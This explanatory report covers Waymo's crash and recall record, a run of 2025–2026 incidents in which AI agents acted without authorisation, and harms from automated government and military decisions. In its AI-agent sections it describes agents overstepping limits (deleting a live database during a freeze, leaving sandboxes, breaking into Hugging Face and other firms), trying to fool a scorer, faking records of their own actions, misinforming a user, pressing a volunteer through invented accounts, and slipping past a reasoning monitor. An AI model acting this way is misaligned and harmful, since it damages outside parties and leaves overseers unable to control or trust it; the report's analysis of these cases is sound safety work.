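Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. An empty car has no occupant to injure, which makes its crashes look milder. In the more serious crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent gap.

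Miles driven empty are relevant to pedestrians and other drivers, who benefit from a low injury rate whether or not the taxi is carrying anyone, but less relevant to passengers deciding how to travel. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, and all of its injury crashes were counted against only the other half, the rate would double to 1.42 per million miles, which is still 64% below the human rate.

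Another weakness is that the operators write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts and compared its answers with facts that companies must enter in separate fields of the same reports. The points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Where a report named a police agency, the model classified 47% of the crashes as too minor for the police, almost always because the written account did not mention them. The IIHS relied heavily on these accounts and could have missed crashes for the same reason. But even if it had missed half of Waymo's crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below that of human drivers.

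Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, makes a broader criticism in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published before the Cruise dragging. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, and that the error can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes it. One example was "phantom braking", in which a car stops hard for no visible reason. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. The later IIHS study did not find this for Waymo, whose cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers and hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. Waymo's recent recalls do support the argument about hidden errors.

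### School buses, closed lanes and police officers

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted how it would move. If a human driver had made that mistake, probably no other driver would have repeated it that day, but every car in a fleet can repeat a mistake until the company corrects it. Waymo updated its cars and issued its first recall. Recalls of driverless cars are usually software updates, and the correction reaches every car in the fleet.

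Fixes for driverless cars' failures do not always work. In 2025 Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. American drivers must stop for such a bus because children may be crossing. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. It recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). NHTSA then received further reports, and on 6 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

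The reports show that the problem continued after Waymo installed a fix across its fleet. The timing does not prove the fix was useless, because the period after it was longer and Waymo's fleet was growing. The failure rates before and after the fix are unknown because there is no public count of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

In 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to a 2026 Verge report, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. The NTSB is investigating.

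California took stronger action in November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. It called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

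Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its safety work and said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes 11 times and will stay off freeways while Waymo develops a fix.

The favourable injury figures cannot settle whether California was right, because Waymo and the IIHS both compared crashes on ordinary streets and excluded freeways. A worker in a closed freeway lane may be on foot while cars approach at 60 mph. Eleven entries without an injury are near misses, and they are better evidence of that danger than millions of miles driven on city streets.

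### New kinds of crash, fewer injuries

Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to March 2026 show how unevenly the improvement is spread:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle rear-ending another | 139 | 73 |
| Pedestrian hit | 81 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 |
| Cyclist hit | 56 | 9 |

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end collisions as human drivers would, but these collisions make up 47% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 16% for human drivers. The share is larger because other crashes have fallen much further. A list of Waymo's crashes alone might therefore wrongly suggest that the cars have a serious problem with rear-end collisions. Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share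 of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. Jang's findings cover only the mix of crashes, so they cannot show who crashes more often.

The same arithmetic applies to failures that human drivers would hardly ever cause. If a new software fault had caused another 100 injury crashes over those 220 million miles, Waymo's total would have risen from 156 to 256, which is still about 70% fewer than the 863 that human drivers would have had. Anyone who wanted to take the cars off the road altogether would have to count the injuries that human drivers would cause instead.

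A good average safety record still doesn't justify leaving a known fault uncorrected. When a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, it puts children at risk, and its skill at intersections doesn't protect them. One child's death would barely change the overall injury rate. Regulators can also restrict the dangerous activity while keeping the other benefits, as California did when it closed freeways to Waymo but left city streets open.

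### Why one company's record does not cover another's

Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. For 2021 to 2024, it found 89 crashes serious enough for a police report involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving those of Zoox, another driverless taxi company. Those totals include tests with a safety driver. Cruise's rate would be 10 such crashes per million miles if its cars had driven 5 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the IIHS study, but two per million, or half the human rate, if they had driven 25 million. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied.

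National statistics on "driverless cars" can consist almost entirely of one company's crashes. Companies describe driverless operation differently in their reports, and Jang found that one common way of selecting driverless crashes picked out 456 from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 were Waymo's. A newspaper could present such a figure as the record of the whole industry.

Companies also differ in ways that affect safety. Uber's software determined how long its car waited before braking, and Uber's managers chose to leave one person, who was distracted, in charge of the car. Waymo had no part in either. Macrae reports that Uber could put new software on public roads without it first passing a set series of track tests, and that staff who noticed a danger had no power to halt testing. Another company could use the same sensors as Waymo and still run its tests as Uber did.

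A company's safety record may not hold when its cars move to a new place. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had located the bus correctly, but the software discarded that reading and used an estimate based on the length of an ordinary bus. Cummings cites the crash to warn that a fleet that does well in one city may struggle in another with different buses. Waymo's figures come from cities with hardly any snow, so they cannot show how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

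## What did AI agents do without authorisation in 2025 and 2026?

Most public knowledge of AI agents' unauthorised actions comes from individual cases that users or AI companies have described. There is no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate per mile to show how often such actions happen. Some of the cases happened during ordinary work, but the most serious happened in tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

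### The deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying it out. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

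Lemkin, the user, caught the problem himself. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked and ignored explicit instructions. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate, and this one had just misinformed Lemkin about the recovery.

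The agent could still change live data during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced a technical barrier between live databases and the ones developers use for testing. Replit also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes but not make them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could hack. The prototype carried out most of the break-in.

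The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block risky hacking. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with another research group, Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared internal service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

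The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the prototype and other research models. OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it could not find |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed this and the message board |
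| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access |
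| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents were doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it cut the agents off two days after they entered its production systems, according to the dates Dubach takes from Hugging Face's report. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents had entered and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen the warning signs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

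The delay was partly a failure to act on signs that OpenAI had detected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym run and knew that agents were using a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When the service crashed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. They repaired the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and the tests resumed.

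### What the intrusion damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Elastic, citing Hugging Face's later findings, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests in five datasets. However, agents copied some private test data into a public dataset.

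Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It also brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. To work out what had happened, it had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it used a model running on its own computers.

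The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four outside services that agents had used during the incident. Agents used two of the accounts for staging or storage and only read data from the other two.

Between 13 and 19 July, the agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

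### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Some were probably impossible because the weakness that the agent had to use could not be exploited in practice. ExploitGym's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance which weaknesses are usable.

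Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the flags. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. According to METR, the agents spent most of their work from then on trying to fool or alter this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

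OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The flags the agents already had would have passed, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

This account differs from OpenAI's July account, which described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. METR found that agents gave several reasons for joining, including a search for answers to particular tasks, but that curiosity about the scorer was the most common. METR's evidence is the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which does not always reflect everything that determines its actions.

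That text also shows that some agents had identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission to continue. Other agents refused to take part. One described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical", and another took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

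The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found faked output in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All the examples were small tests that a reader could easily spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents seemed to be hiding their cheating from the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Greenblatt also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

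OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. Models learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and sometimes they earn it in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the system became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training agents to work in teams. The prototype was also in training while the first message board was running and agents could get online.

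### The safeguards that were missing

The test left out several protections that OpenAI's customers have when they use its models, including standing instructions, filters for dangerous requests and a second system that reviews an agent's actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, that rate could fall more than a hundredfold.

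The number of agents that would still have misbehaved depends on the original rate as well as the ratio. If half of them attacked other systems without the production setup, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200, or 100 attackers among 20,000 agents. But with fewer attackers, the message board that the agents depended on to share what they found would have been less likely to form.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but had not switched them on for these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using the findings of its investigation, so detecting this incident would be easier than detecting an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they left the agents running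 after receiving an alert and correctly identifying its cause.

### What outsiders could check

Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail. OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

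The agreement with OpenAI limited their work in several ways:

- **Dates:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The first warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network fell outside it.
- **Subject:** the investigators could study what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how OpenAI responded.
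- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others.
- **Data:** the records left out a small part of the activity. There was also far too much to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some wording and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

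The numbers of agents and messages therefore come from an outside check of OpenAI's records, but the hundredfold reduction, the claim about the monitors and the explanation for the slow response come from OpenAI alone. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether it had told the agents to stay away from other people's computers.

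### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. It had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it did not monitor the tests as they ran.

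AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used accounts in the names of several invented people to press one of the project's volunteers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

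The activity began on 25 July and continued for three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and found no resulting harm. It considers some of the attempts near misses because they failed only thanks to alert people, not a technical barrier.

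By these figures, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unauthorised action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, though. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used them. The rate might have been much lower if the agents had been unable to find each other's work.

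AISI accidentally made some tasks harder by giving instructions that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them not to deceive people, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need this instruction.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A fourth case became known in August.

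In every case, the agent's task was to find a flag on a fictional target's computer. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, had built the exercise. The agent's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the agent access. The tests ran without the usual filters, and nobody monitored them live.

| Model | What the agent did | What resulted |
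|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No worse than the other three cases, in Anthropic's preliminary view |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The agent took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software library | 15 outside systems ran it, and the agent entered a security company's database |
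| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The agent stopped after concluding that the company was real |

The incidents went unnoticed for a long time, except for the malicious program, which the software library's own security system removed after about an hour. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, and Anthropic found it seven months later. The earliest of the other three happened in April. When Anthropic contacted the victims in late July, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything.

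Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which an agent had broken into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. That search missed the Opus 4.6 case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed them. This second search found all four known cases again, which is some reason to trust it, and no others of similar severity.

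In July Anthropic regarded the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The agents had written that they were in a simulation, and it seemed reasonable for them to act accordingly. By 9 September Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The agents had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had kept pursuing their task when this could do harm.

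Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

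The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. In most reruns from similar points, it continued the attack.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always correctly wrote beforehand that their surroundings were simulated, so they could behave differently on the real internet.

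Safeguards had mixed results in tests. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its public models would have stopped the three main cases. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model repeated the claim that nothing was real so often that the monitor accepted it. OpenAI's monitors, which also read reasoning, did well on the Hugging Face records, where agents often stated plainly what they were doing.

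Anthropic still believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. It could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training.

### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a security test. Meta's spokesperson blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that the same fault was behind Anthropic's cases and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

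One contractor's mistake therefore led to the Meta case and all four Anthropic cases, so these five break-ins are less independent than they look, even though they involve two developers. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the agents found their own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number of companies at three.

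### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

By late September, these cases seemed to be a few among many. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. The figure came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

The sources' counts include any case in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, leaving a sandbox, setting up a message board, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Some cases came from real use and others from tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

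The total reflects hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. The reported figures leave the failure rate very uncertain, because ten thousand incidents would be 2% of 500,000 runs but only 0.2% of 5 million. Dividing incidents by runs would not give a true failure rate anyway, because some of the incidents happened outside tests.

Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs on tasks that an agent could solve only by escaping. Most users never set such a task, so the rate can mislead readers about ordinary use.

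The number of incidents depends heavily on what is counted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report published in May described 44 incidents in which agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or leaving a sandbox. METR documented selected cases, while the tens of thousands reported by Axios's sources four months later included every problematic step that the companies' searches had turned up. The increase therefore does not mean that agents became hundreds of times worse.

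Incidents not known to have caused harm may still have caused some. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them. A company that searches only its own records may see that an agent sent data to an outside website, but not what happened to the data afterwards.

Some incidents that emerged that month did affect outsiders. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. They had also tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe case the company had found.

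## What happened when governments and armed forces relied on automated decisions?

The AI agents of 2026 did damage by doing things nobody had authorised. Governments have harmed far more people with much simpler software, because officials authorised it to make decisions. Agencies in Michigan and Australia wrongly claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a calculation simple enough for a single spreadsheet cell. Neither program was AI in the current sense, but both could act against people without an official approving each decision. Armed forces have also used automated systems to help decide what to attack, and people have died when those decisions were wrong.

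### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system compared the income claimants reported with the wages employers reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud.

Many mismatches were false. According to the claimants' account, described in the federal appeals court decision *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), one reason was that the software spread a person's earnings for a three-month quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a roofer earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would spread the $6,500 over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, and the roofer would seem to have hidden $4,000 in earnings.

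MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software classed as suspicious, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. State law let the agency demand the benefits back along with a penalty of four times their value. A person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000, before interest.

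In 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong in total, and the agency refunded roughly $21 million. The widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the computer-only cases. Staff also let through a great many false accusations. The lower error rate in the second row suggests that they caught some mistakes, although they may also have handled different kinds of case.

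Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency often sent its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Many learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline had passed. The agency stopped making computer-only findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

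More accurate software would have helped only partly, because fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two sets of wage records cannot show what a person intended. The agency had decided to treat a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It divided the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office by 26 and compared the result with what welfare recipients had reported each fortnight. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed benefits during term would seem to have been earning all year.

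Officials had previously used such averages mainly as a reason to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, the government used the average to calculate their debt. Because staff no longer had to make these enquiries, the government could increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

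The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. Some recipients may have owed something, but the government had no legal right to calculate debts by averaging, so every debt based on averaging alone was invalid.

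Some people won their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled several times that averaging income could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to a higher level, where decisions are public. It cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that the claimant's debt was unlawful.

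The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but it cost more than it saved. On top of the refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in an early settlement and another A$475 million in 2025.

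Robodebt's software did the sum correctly every time. The fault lay with the officials and ministers who chose the rule, and with the institution that kept using it after its own lawyers and a tribunal had said it was wrong. Although people ran the scheme throughout, hardly anyone was responsible for individual debts.

### The Patriot shootdowns

A government cannot undo a missile strike the way it can refund a debt it wrongly claimed. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down those it classifies as threats. Its crew can decide whether to fire or let the system fire automatically.

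On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. An American F-16 pilot later attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane, but nobody died. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

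A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the loss of the Tornado to several failures. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, perhaps because its equipment had lost power. The battery crew's full communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily check with other units. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had only seconds to overrule the computer.

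In the second case, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although the officer had not ordered it to shoot.

In a 2005 summary of its review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the crews had worked under a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly planes were in the air. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better ways to identify aircraft and share information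 between units.

The Patriot's failure rate in the board's figures depends heavily on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly planes, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Patriots also engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully in the board's view, so two of 11 engagements, nearly one in five, destroyed a friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, and the rate per engagement to an officer deciding how far to trust the system when it reports a target.

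Safety drivers in test cars can stop paying attention, but even an alert missile crew may fail to correct a computer's mistake. People tend not to look for evidence against an answer a computer has given them, especially when they are short of time, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

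### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to a CNN story that Egypt Independent carried.

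By 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school strike. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026). By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that US forces carried out the strike, despite President Trump's claims to the contrary, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Investigators submitted a fuller report in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. An official told CNN that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them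 until after the elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

So far, accounts of the cause depend on unnamed officials, most of whom blame old intelligence. The military believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school stood within the Guard's compound, but that satellite images showed someone had since added walls and a separate entrance. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

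### What Maven did and did not do

The AI system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and lets military staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials have said the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. It supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

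Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude models scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

It is much less clear whether Maven selected the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people instead. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades, and the analysts had failed to notice or record the school. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

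Both accounts could be true. If Maven drew on the old list, it could have recommended a site that people had wrongly put on it. People would then have made the original error, and the software would have passed it on faster and perhaps made it look recently checked.

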